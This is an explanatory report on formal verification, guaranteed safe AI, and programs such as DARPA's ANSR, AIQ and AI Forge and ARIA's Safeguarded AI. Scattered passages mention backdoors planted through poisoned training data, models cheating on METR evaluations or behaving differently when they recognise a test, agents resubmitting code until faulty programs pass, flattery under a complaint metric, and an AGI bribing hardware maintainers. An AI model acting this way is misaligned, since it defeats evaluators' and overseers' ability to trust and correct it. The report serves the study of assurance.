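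The estimate is quick to compute because it depends only on the current hidden state and automaton state. Ctrl-G works backwards from the end of the text and fills in a table with the chance of success from every pair of states. The team used 32,768 hidden states, so with a three-state automaton the table has 98,304 entries for each position. The total time is proportional to nmh², where n is the length of the text, m the number of transitions in the automaton and h the number of hidden states.

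The guarantee is exact even though the HMM only approximates the language model. The last column of the table contains 1 for accepting states and 0 for all others, so any token that makes the rule impossible to satisfy gets a weight of zero. A poor HMM makes the writing awkward, but the text still follows the rule as long as some permitted text fits within the maximum length. As with Revel's shield, the guarantee doesn't require proving anything about the network.

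Simpler tools also block impossible tokens, but they don't look ahead. When the team asked for a sentence ending with "in the park", one such tool attached the phrase to an unrelated fragment, while Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

### How well Ctrl-G did in tests

In one set of tests, GPT2-large, a small model by current standards, had to write sentences using three to five given words. With Ctrl-G, it included all the words every time. An earlier method that steered the same kind of model with a trained classifier did so 47% of the time.

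The team then applied Ctrl-G to TULU2-7B, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, and compared it with much larger models from OpenAI. Each system had to continue a story or fill a gap in one. In most of the 800 examples, the new text had to include up to three key phrases, keep to a certain number of words, or both. People rated the writing from 1 to 5 without knowing the rules. The table shows how often each system obeyed them, and how often it also earned a rating above 3:

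| System | Continuing: rules obeyed | Continuing: obeyed and rated above 3 | Filling a gap: rules obeyed | Filling a gap: obeyed and rated above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULU2-7B alone | 23% | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 43% | 43% | 29% | 2% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 56% | 36% | 24% |
| TULU2-7B with Ctrl-G | 100% | 92% | 100% | 79% |

GPT-4 wrote the better continuations, with an average rating of 4.40 against 4.08 for Ctrl-G, but often ignored the rules.

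The comparison is a little unfair to the larger models. Each system made 128 attempts at every example, and the team kept the most probable one, whether or not it obeyed the rules. A short program could have checked the word counts and phrases and discarded the attempts that failed. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of obeying the rules, at least one of the 128 would almost certainly do so. Ctrl-G is more valuable for rules that a model almost never satisfies by chance. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a model from 2026 would break such rules.

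These tests included larger models only for comparison, and Ctrl-G did not control them. Ctrl-G needs the model's next-token probabilities at every step and many samples from the model (5 million for TULU2-7B). A company can get both from its own model, but an outside user usually can't. The UCLA team had wondered whether an HMM could imitate a model a hundred times larger than those in its earlier work, and the results with TULU2-7B suggest that it can. The guarantee would still hold on a frontier model, but these tests don't show how good the writing would be.

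### Why a rule about text doesn't make it true or safe

Zhang and colleagues also tried Ctrl-G on school mathematics and found that enforcing a rule about a solution's form did not ensure a correct answer. On 293 of 1,319 problems, TULU2-7B had failed to use all the numbers in the question. The team used Ctrl-G to push the model to include them, took 16 solutions to each of these problems and chose the most common answer. Accuracy on these problems rose by 3.4 percentage points, to 28.3%.

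A military user would have the same problem. A rule could ensure that every surveillance report includes a count of civilians in the area, but the model could satisfy the rule with a wrong count. An automaton that reads only the report cannot detect the error, because the correct count depends on the scene.

The effects of a text are even harder to control than its truth. A rule that bans the word "attack" still permits "engage the target". Rules are more useful when a model's output is a command from a short list, because engineers can decide in advance which commands to allow. But "open valve 3" may be safe when a tank is empty and dangerous when it is full, so the rule also has to account for the tank's state. Something outside the language model has to supply that information, and the guarantee depends on its accuracy.

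### Why proofs don't reach whole frontier models

The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million weights. The UCLA team puts GPT-3.5 at 175 billion, more than a thousand times as many. Language models are also harder to verify because they are transformers, which verifiers struggle with even at a tiny fraction of that size.

Even with faster verifiers, it would still be unclear what to prove. One candidate is that a model's answer keeps the same meaning when a user rewords the question, but nobody has a formula for "the same meaning". There are also about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible 100-token prompts, and they don't form a simple range like the brightness of a pixel.

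A proof about a single token wouldn't be enough either. The model chooses each token based on the ones before it, often with some randomness, so a long answer involves thousands of linked decisions. If the model can search the web or run programs, the proof would also have to cover whatever those tools might return, because the results become part of the model's input.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues therefore recommend against aiming for a proof of the whole model. Their proposal concerns foundation models in machines such as cars and drones. Foundation models are large models, including language models, that people adapt to many tasks. The 14 authors include Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University, one of the institutions on ANSR's assurance side.

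### What engineers could verify instead

Zheng and colleagues want the foundation model to assist the system without controlling it directly. The model interprets images and instructions and adds its conclusions to an explicit world model, like the one in NEUSIS, that other programs can check. Each connection between parts has a contract that specifies the assumptions about a part's inputs and the guarantees about its outputs.

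Suppose a drone's vision model has a contract to report people's positions to within 2 m in daylight, or "unknown" when it can't. The planner's contract is to keep the drone at least 7 m from every reported position. If both contracts hold, the drone stays at least 5 m from every person. A verifier can check the planner, which is an ordinary program, and the geometry that links the two contracts. Evidence that the vision model meets its contract has to come from tests or a statistical bound.

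Zheng and colleagues use testing to find situations in which a contract fails and to help engineers decide when the drone should stop relying on the vision model. If position errors start to exceed 2 m below a certain light level, a monitor can switch to a simple, verified controller when the light drops to that level. They acknowledge that such thresholds are empirical evidence, not formal guarantees.

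They also suggest using foundation models to write specifications and tests, as long as other programs check the results. One of their examples, TARGET, translates traffic laws from ordinary language into a small formal language. Software then checks the translation and turns it into simulated driving scenarios. These checks can find contradictions and impossible scenes, but a translation can pass them all and still misstate the law, so their proposal allows for human review.

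The design resembles the tools attached to a model that DARPA criticised when it launched CLARA, except that the model can't skip the checks. The monitor and fallback come from an older design called Simplex and can cause the frequent interruptions that DARPA complained about in 2022.

This is a research agenda, and it reports no test of the complete design. Its weakest point is the step from images to symbols. As with the half-hidden school bus, a valid proof doesn't help if the vision model misses a person. The contract could require the model to detect people as well as locate them, but then the tests would have to establish how often it detects them.

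The proposal also suits a drone better than a language model working as an office assistant. When a monitor finds a fault, a drone can hover or land, and a language model drafting a legal argument can stop and ask for help. But it is much harder to write a monitor that recognises a bad legal argument than one that detects a fault in a drone.

### What evaluators can learn from queries alone

AIQ's approach fits frontier models better in one respect: it does not require analysing the weights. According to *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), the most powerful models usually run on their developers' computers, and outsiders can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Some services also return the probability of an output, but do not show how the model arrived at it.

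Evaluators only need to query a model to get a statistical bound. The earlier figure of 738 random questions for a margin of 5 percentage points applies to frontier models too, since the calculation doesn't depend on the model's size. Evaluators can also use other models' answers to reduce the number of questions. When Helm and colleagues gave each model one question per task, the resulting score differed from its score on all the questions by an average of 29.2 points in one collection of tests and 22.4 in the other. Combining that score with other models' results reduced these errors to 12.6 and 6.8 points.

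Developers of frontier models most need that method for a model that surpasses all its predecessors, but it is least reliable there because such a model may have no close match among them. Benchmark records are also incomplete. Helm and colleagues cite a compilation of 133 benchmarks for frontier models in which only 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs have a published score.

Some faults are almost impossible to find by asking a model random questions. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a report on research problems in national security, warns that a small number of manipulated training files can give a model a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in particular situations. If the trigger is an exact sequence of unusual words, a million ordinary questions may never include it. A bound on the average failure rate calculated from those questions would be correct, but an attacker who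 knew the trigger could cause a failure every time.

An outside evaluator also has to trust that the company won't update the model without changing its name, because the old test results would no longer apply. AIQ planned to imitate secret models by fine-tuning open ones, which avoids this problem during the program but not afterwards. In December 2025, Kitware said it would check the program's theories on "current, full-scale AI models", but no results seem to be public.

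### One model, several scores

AIQ also assumes that a model has a single capability to measure and predict. Evidence from 2026 casts doubt on this assumption, though it supports the concern about scoring that DARPA raised in the program's solicitation.

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. A model attempts them through a harness, which is software that passes it information, carries out its actions and manages its memory of earlier steps. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features OpenAI had designed.

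The scores are 37 points apart, more than seven times AIQ's 5-point margin. A prediction of 81% would have missed both by more than 18 points. A theory might still predict each score accurately if it accounted for the harness. But it would then be a theory about the model and harness together, and a customer who built a different harness would need a new prediction.

How a test is scored can matter even more. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

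A smoother scoring rule wouldn't resolve this disagreement over whether cheating counts as failure, though it would remove the jump from "wrong" to "right" in a five-digit sum. Counting cheating as failure makes sense to a manager who wants to know whether the model will do a job as instructed. A security officer might care more about what the model can achieve by any means, including forbidden ones. A theory of the model's capability therefore has to begin by choosing which of these abilities it describes.

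MAGNET's evaluation cards could address part of this problem. A card could specify the harness, the model version and how cheating was handled, which would make the claim narrower but precise enough to test. Behaviour in the test might still differ from behaviour in use, because capable agents can learn that they are in a test environment and exploit this, as DARPA notes in the AI Forge report.

### Guarantees for one use, or one output

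Despite these difficulties, a guarantee that covers only one use of a model can still be useful. Suppose an air force uses a frontier model only to sort maintenance reports into 12 categories. Evaluators can fix the prompt, harness and model version, draw 738 past reports at random, and compare the model's choices with those of experienced mechanics. This gives them a bound on how often the model agrees with the mechanics on this task. The harness no longer causes uncertainty because the air force uses the same one in testing and in service. But if the aircraft or the style of the reports changes, the evaluators have to repeat the test.

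Another option is to check each output, regardless of how the model produced it. An audit in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) shows why this can be better than testing a program in advance. In the summer of 2026, a programming community held contests for fast mathematical routines and invited people to enter with their AI agents. One contest was for QR factorisation, which splits a matrix (a table of numbers) into two factors with convenient properties. The winning program was 107 times faster than the organisers' baseline, a standard routine.

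The five highest-ranked programs had passed every accuracy test in the contest. The auditors then ran each on 1,050 further test cases, using the contest's own input generator, accuracy requirements and checker. The baseline passed all of them, but all five programs failed some. The winner failed 155, and two of the others failed about a third.

Repeated attempts may help explain how faulty programs got through. One participant reported more than 1,500 submissions in two weeks. Suppose a program fails on 15% of inputs and a contest uses 20 random tests. The program has a 4% chance of passing them all, but if 1,500 such programs had independent results, about 58 would pass. The usual statistical bound holds only if evaluators choose the program before seeing its test results, so it doesn't apply when someone keeps trying until a program passes, which an AI agent can easily do.

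The same checker would have caught all 155 failures if it had examined each result while the fast program was in use. The software could then have discarded each bad result and run the baseline routine. Nobody would need to trust the fast program or the AI system that may have helped to write it.

This would eliminate most of the speed gain. If real inputs caused failures as often as the audit's did, and every task took the same time, the software would need the slow routine for about 15% of tasks. The average speed would then be about six times the baseline instead of 107 times, even if the checks took no time.

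Output checks work for frontier models of any size, but only when the output can be checked before it does harm. For example, a computer can check a matrix factorization by multiplying the two factors and comparing the result with the original matrix. It has no similar test for whether an intelligence summary omits something important, and much of the military's interest in language models is in work of that kind.

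### Safety cases and DARPA's newer plans

When no single check can cover a use, developers need an argument that combines several kinds of evidence. OpenAI called for safety cases in September 2026. A safety case is essentially the same as an assurance case, and industries such as nuclear power were using them long before ANSR began, so the resemblance to DARPA's approach is not evidence that DARPA influenced OpenAI.

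A safety case for a frontier model would be harder to write than ANSR's case for a drone. ANSR's teams could compare the assured region with the situations a particular mission was likely to involve. A general-purpose assistant has no comparable set of situations, because its users decide what to ask. Its developer might instead argue that the model can't do serious harm whatever it is asked, or that monitors and restrictions on its access would contain the damage. The two arguments need different evidence, and a high average score on a benchmark is weak evidence for either.

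DARPA now describes a similar mixture of evidence in AI Forge, a program it developed with the US National Science Foundation and in collaboration with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the 1 June launch announcement, says universities will lead the projects and AI companies will take part in the forum that guides and funds them. The research agenda draws on a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies and senior AI officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The program is meant to give university researchers access to computing power and models they could rarely afford themselves.

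The agenda contains 15 challenges under three headings. Several take up problems that the earlier programs left open for frontier models:

- **Interpretability** is about understanding why a system behaves as it does. One challenge is to find which internal mechanisms cause a decision and predict how they will behave under stress. Another is to trace failures that appear only after a long series of steps, without access to the model's internals.
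- **Control** covers ways of keeping a system within its instructions. Researchers are to design sandboxes, which are restricted environments for AI agents, with limits that people can verify. Since checking every action could be too slow, DARPA suggests requiring approval in advance only for the riskiest ones.
- **Adversarial robustness** means withstanding deliberate attacks. DARPA considers it probably impossible to guarantee the integrity of training data collected from the internet. It asks instead for ways to limit how much a corrupted part of the data can influence a model.

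One control challenge has an aim close to AIQ's. DARPA wants evaluations that credibly predict how an AI agent will perform, because it believes that today's fixed benchmarks do not. Here it is seeking empirical evidence rather than the mathematical guarantees sought in AIQ. That evidence would support a broader assurance case, alongside interpretability, monitoring and containment. Evaluators are to disrupt the agent's environment, search for deception, and estimate the risk of rare catastrophes as well as average performance. This suggests that DARPA expects no single theorem or test to be enough for agents, but it is not a judgment on AIQ, whose first full evaluation may still be unfinished.

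AI Forge is too new to have produced results. DARPA's web page *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to the program's first request for information from universities. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* reports that by August 2026 the forum was accepting universities as members and its first cycle had closed.

DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office has a general solicitation, dated 22 June 2026, for ideas that don't fit an existing program. The office asks for AI that is assured, understandable to soldiers and much more energy-efficient, and for ways to reduce the risk of "misalignment of machine actions and human interests". The solicitation has no numerical targets like AIQ's 5%.

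The solicitation also names formal methods as DARPA's preferred way to make software resilient. These methods produce evidence of correctness that a computer can check, and DARPA claims that, used with good judgement, they can remove nearly all the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit. The claim is about software, where engineers can write down what each part should do. In a system built on a frontier model, it covers the sandbox, the monitor and the program that checks the outputs, but not the model's judgement.

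## How do the programs relate to guaranteed safe AI?

Guaranteed safe AI is a research agenda that seeks quantitative safety guarantees for all kinds of AI systems, including future ones more capable than people. ANSR is the closest of DARPA's three programs to this agenda, CLARA supplies some of the components the agenda needs, and AIQ addresses a different question.

Seventeen researchers, among them the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, defined the agenda in May 2024. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, ask for three components:

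- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what its makers are uncertain about.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

In the braking drone example that illustrated Revel's shield, the drone's physics is the world model, the rule that it must never hit the wall is the specification, and the verifier produces the stopping-distance proof.

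Without a world model, a verifier can only check how outputs relate to inputs. It could prove that the drone brakes whenever its sensor reads less than 8 m, but not that braking at 8 m prevents a crash.

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone can't give enough assurance for dangerous systems. They point out that OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. They compare AI testing with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

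### Grades of assurance

The agenda covers a range of methods, which Dalrymple and colleagues grade by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
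| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Logic with some terms defined by neural networks | Automated search for failures from outside |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, using internal states too |
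| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people want, in all contexts | The same coverage, starting with likely failures |
| 8 | | | Coverage with a known remainder after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound limit on the probability of failure, or a proof |
| 10 | | | The same, short enough for people to check |

The three scales are separate, so a 5 on one isn't equivalent to a 5 on another. Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees.

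The braking drone's proof is short enough for level 10, and its specification is at level 3. Its world model fits level 3 at best by the definitions of Dalrymple and colleagues, although they put hand-built models at level 4 or 5. The model falls short of level 4 because nobody has derived its braking figure from physical law. A heavy payload can make that figure wrong, as the earlier calculation showed, and a level 10 proof doesn't correct the error.

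They give a simple formula for the effect of such doubts. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A drone that acts ten times a second takes 3,000 steps in a five-minute flight. The guarantee for that flight is 97% if ε is one in 100,000, but only 5% if ε is one in 1,000. The drone may still be quite safe at 5%, but the proof gives hardly any reason to think so. Since ε has to come from data, the guarantee depends on measurement as well as proof.

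### Is proof the only path?

Two of the seventeen researchers, Tegmark and Omohundro, had already made a stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argue that provable safety is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. They expect a hostile AGI to find and exploit any weakness, but no amount of intelligence would allow it to prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible.

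In their plan, AI systems would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as "proof-carrying code", which comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Special hardware would run code only after checking its proof. If a terrorist wanted to spread a virus, the design software, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs people finally deploy will mostly not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify, whereas ANSR keeps the network and puts checks around it. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a toy version of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan. A network learned to add numbers, an automated tool turned what it had learned into Python code, and the researchers proved in the verification language Dafny that the code adds any numbers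 correctly. Addition has an exact definition, unlike concepts such as "pedestrian".

The "only path" argument also assumes that a proof removes the weaknesses an adversary could use, but it removes only those that the world model can represent. An AGI that can't break a proved program might still bribe the person who maintains the hardware, unless the model includes that person. Dalrymple and colleagues are more cautious, even though they include Tegmark and Omohundro. They recommend a portfolio that includes testing, and allow that other approaches might provide quantitative guarantees.

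### How the three programs fit the framework

| Program | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSR | Models of the vehicle and its surroundings, often hand-built | Mission rules, such as distances and forbidden zones | Proofs, monitors and statistical bounds, joined in an assurance case |
| CLARA | Rules and facts, some of them supplied by networks; no required model of an action's consequences | Written rules, such as rules of engagement | A logical proof of each answer |
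| AIQ | None of the outside world | None of harm; the target is a predicted score | Theorems about performance, which other teams test |

ANSR's assured region is where the world model and the proof both hold. Dalrymple and colleagues would also want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. But ANSR's teams could limit themselves to one mission and estimate the risk outside the region.

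A CLARA system that follows the school bus rule would have a level 4 specification, because the rule is written in logic but a network decides what counts as a bus. To show that a permitted attack would be safe, the system would also need a model of where the weapon might land and who might walk into the area before it lands.

AIQ is the furthest of the three programs from the framework, because even a perfect prediction of a model's capability doesn't define harm or prove anything about consequences. A theory that correctly predicts a model's 90% score on virology questions meets AIQ's target, but the score doesn't show whether the answers would help a doctor or someone making a weapon.

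AIQ could still be useful to the guaranteed safe AI agenda. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that a rigorous theory of generalization will let evaluators extrapolate from a limited set of tests to a broader domain, which is close to what AIQ seeks. Such a theory could also supply error rates for the learned parts of a larger system, such as the bus detector. Dalrymple and colleagues also think precautions should increase with a system's capabilities, so a reliable forecast of a system's virology score could show its developer that stricter guarantees are needed.

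Dalrymple and colleagues worry that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. This worry would apply to AIQ's predictions too.

### When harm passes through people

People, unlike walls, react to a drone. Suppose an ANSR drone wrongly marks a civilian as hostile on its map, and a soldier fires at that person. The drone has still met its specification, because it hit nothing and entered no forbidden zone. To cover this harm, the world model has to include the soldier's reaction to the map.

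Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, because such a model would amount to an AGI. They suggest defining a set of things a person might do, without assigning them probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them.

The result then depends on what engineers put in the set:

- If soldiers may fire at anyone marked hostile, the system is safe only if it never gives a civilian that label.
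- If they may also fire at people marked neutral, no map can satisfy the specification.
- If they always confirm a target themselves and never make a mistake, the proof is easy, but a tired soldier can break the assumption.

A general assistant lacks even a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, but whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful would require reliably reading its beliefs, which is difficult with a black-box model.

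Developers could choose something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, but a system optimized to reduce complaints might do so by flattering its users. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

One partial solution is to write the specification for the whole system instead of each part. Engineers can require that a car never hits a pedestrian, even though nobody can define exactly what a pedestrian looks like in every image. This works for cars and drones because the harm is a physical event. Misinformation has no comparable event to prohibit, and even a true photograph can mislead people out of context.

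### Shared people, citations and funding

DARPA issued ANSR's solicitation in June 2022, so ANSR can't have been a response to either paper. AIQ's solicitation came only a few weeks after the 2024 paper, and CLARA's came almost two years after it. It is unconfirmed whether either of these solicitations cites the agenda. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge no DARPA funding.

The strongest personal link between the programs and guaranteed safe AI is Sanjit Seshia of Berkeley, a core author of the 2024 paper "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI". Berkeley had both an algorithm team and an assurance team in ANSR, but Seshia's part in the program is unconfirmed. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" cites work he wrote with Vazquez-Chanlatte and a 2023 paper by Yalcinkaya and others. Yalcinkaya and Vazquez-Chanlatte later worked together on the Berkeley method that gives a network its goals as automata. Ding Zhao,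 another of the paper's seventeen authors, works at Carnegie Mellon, which also had an ANSR team, but sharing a large university is weak evidence of a connection.

The two efforts also draw on some of the same research. DARPA cited the scene model 3DP3 as evidence that symbolic knowledge can correct a network. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the same group's 2021 work as evidence that probabilistic programs make promising world models.

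Other similarities probably come from a common engineering tradition. In the agenda's example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system with a smaller specification takes over if they don't. Assured Autonomy's teams had already used monitors and fallbacks in this way. Dalrymple and colleagues trace their three-part design to a problem-solving program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961.

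### Britain's Safeguarded AI program

The guaranteed safe AI agenda has much closer ties to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) than to DARPA. Amin and Wichers report in *Dominic Cummings' "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that the British government devised ARIA as its own version of DARPA. David Dalrymple was the first director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI program, and his co-author Nora Ammann now runs it. A third co-author, Alessandro Abate, leads one of the theory projects in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

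ARIA is also directly linked to DARPA through its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who previously led DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. HACMS was separate from ANSR, AIQ and CLARA, and dealt with ordinary software, not learned components. It produced formally verified software that withstood sustained red-team attacks on real machines, including a crewed helicopter.

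Safeguarded AI has a budget of £59 million, which is more than ANSR's known $46.62 million at any recent exchange rate.

ARIA originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper". The gatekeeper would check each proposed action against a world model and a specification before allowing it. Revel's monitor does this for a small controller, and ARIA wanted to do the same for tasks such as running an energy network. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were working on applications by that April.

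ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* scheduled that work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. ARIA later stopped selecting an organisation and moved the money to tools for writing and checking formal models. Dalrymple explained the decision in a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway.

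The agency later cancelled the second phase of the physical applications but let existing projects finish. Dalrymple became a technical adviser. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a £20 million cybersecurity call that offers about £2.5–3.5 million to each team building verified software, while CLARA awards are limited to $2 million each. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight cybersecurity projects the agency has funded, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. No results from these projects seem to be public yet. For new applicants, ARIA plans eight-week cycles of work and a central red team to attack each verified system.

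In ANSR and CLARA, DARPA's teams build logic into the AI system so that they can verify the system itself. ARIA now wants to verify the output of frontier models, using the models as they are. The models would write software together with proofs, and only what passes the proof checker would be trusted. Like other output checks, this works with a model of any size.

The new focus also favours problems that need simpler world models. A firewall deals mainly with digital messages, whose format engineers can write down. By contrast, one of ARIA's earlier teams, which studied pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 professionals as part of its work on mathematical models. The change postpones the program's test of physical world models, but it isn't evidence that they had proved too difficult, because ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI and the urgency of cyber defence.

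### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that the agenda won't produce strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. His most basic point is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers used a formal tool to check its landing software for certain internal faults, but the tool couldn't show that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software, so removing every software fault would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

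Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Engineers can include uncertainty in the model and monitor whether it still fits the world. HRL's vehicle in Assured Autonomy combined proofs with a monitor of this kind. This is a good defence of using world models, but the guarantee is still conditional on the model. It doesn't support Tegmark and Omohundro's broader claim that an AGI can't do what is provably impossible, because something proved impossible in the model may still be possible in the world.

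Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, he says, a verifier would need to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data for such a simulation is also lacking. When Google scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the result filled 1.4 petabytes.

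A reader defending the 2024 paper replied that Dickson had attacked a much more ambitious proposal than the one in it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. Dickson's objection fails against this proposal, since such a machine might only need to compare each order with a list, which requires no simulated body. But they also propose a system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. The objection succeeds there, because a newly designed pathogen won't be on any list.

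*Formal Verification is Overrated*, another talk on FAR.AI's website, makes a similar complaint about biology. The speaker supports using AI to write verified tools, but doesn't regard this as a substitute for making capable AI safe, and thinks a developer who gave up such AI for verified tools would fall behind competitors. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost per system to fall, since developers could reuse specifications and verification methods. This is plausible for a firewall, but less so for ANSR's drones, whose specifications change with each mission. *Provably Safe AI* proposes a legal remedy, a ban on AGI without quantitative safety limits, similar to the rules for new drugs.

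The modelling problem also arises in software. Engineers may be able to prove that outsiders can't break into a program. It is much harder to prove that the program will never harm another computer on the internet, because a series of innocent-looking requests could trigger an unknown fault in a server whose code the verifier doesn't have. Defenders of provable safety reply that engineers should also replace the server with one designed to be verifiable. They accept that old systems would remain vulnerable during the transition, which could be long.

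Finally, Dickson asks how a buyer would know that a proof describes the actual machine. The machine could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and a user of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine at all. Tegmark and Omohundro propose secure hardware that checks the proofs itself, and the 2024 paper adds sensors that erase their secret keys if someone tampers with them. Ammann lists this among the problems that need further research. Dickson seems right that physical inspection will be necessary, at least until such hardware exists.

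### What AI-written proofs would change

Formal proofs used to take a great deal of work. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort behind seL4, a small verified core for an operating system, as "gargantuan". They expect AI to remove this obstacle and cite two signs of progress. In 2020, an OpenAI system automatically proved 56.5% of a collection of formal theorems, and in 2022 a system from Meta proved 82.6%.

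AI has since gone well beyond such collections. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean, and warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the program that checks such proofs can be a few hundred lines long.

Proofs that took little work to produce would relieve some of the difficulties that ANSR's teams faced. If a drone's braking changed from 4 to 3 m/s², an AI system could quickly prove a new stopping distance, though someone would still have to measure the braking. The system could also redo an analysis whenever a mission's rules changed.

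The specification can be wrong too. Suppose an AI system has to write a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list provably satisfies it. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Dalrymple told ARIA that a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, since a proof has to cover every case. But a system can still exploit a gap in the specification without cheating the checker.

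Pure mathematics largely avoids these problems. A theorem doesn't depend on measurements, and researchers can usually state it exactly, although they have to check that the Lean version matches. OpenAI's results are therefore good evidence that machines can do much of the proving, but they do little to show that machines can describe a city street or define harm.

Dickson anticipated this in 2024. He accepted that AI would help with proofs, but saw little evidence that it would transform modelling and specification. He argued that experts have already spent millions of hours on fields such as physics and biology, so adding AI systems that only match human experts might not be enough.

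Dalrymple and colleagues expect more help than that from a language model, which can write a world model as a program that people can read, criticise a draft specification, or find cases in which two drafts disagree. In the sorting example, the language model might point out the empty list. It could also suggest that a drone's payload affects its braking, but the engineers would need test flights to measure the effect.

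Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. Ammann expects that as proofs become more common, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions behind them. ARIA is therefore also funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions, and research on how the people affected by a system should decide how much risk is acceptable.
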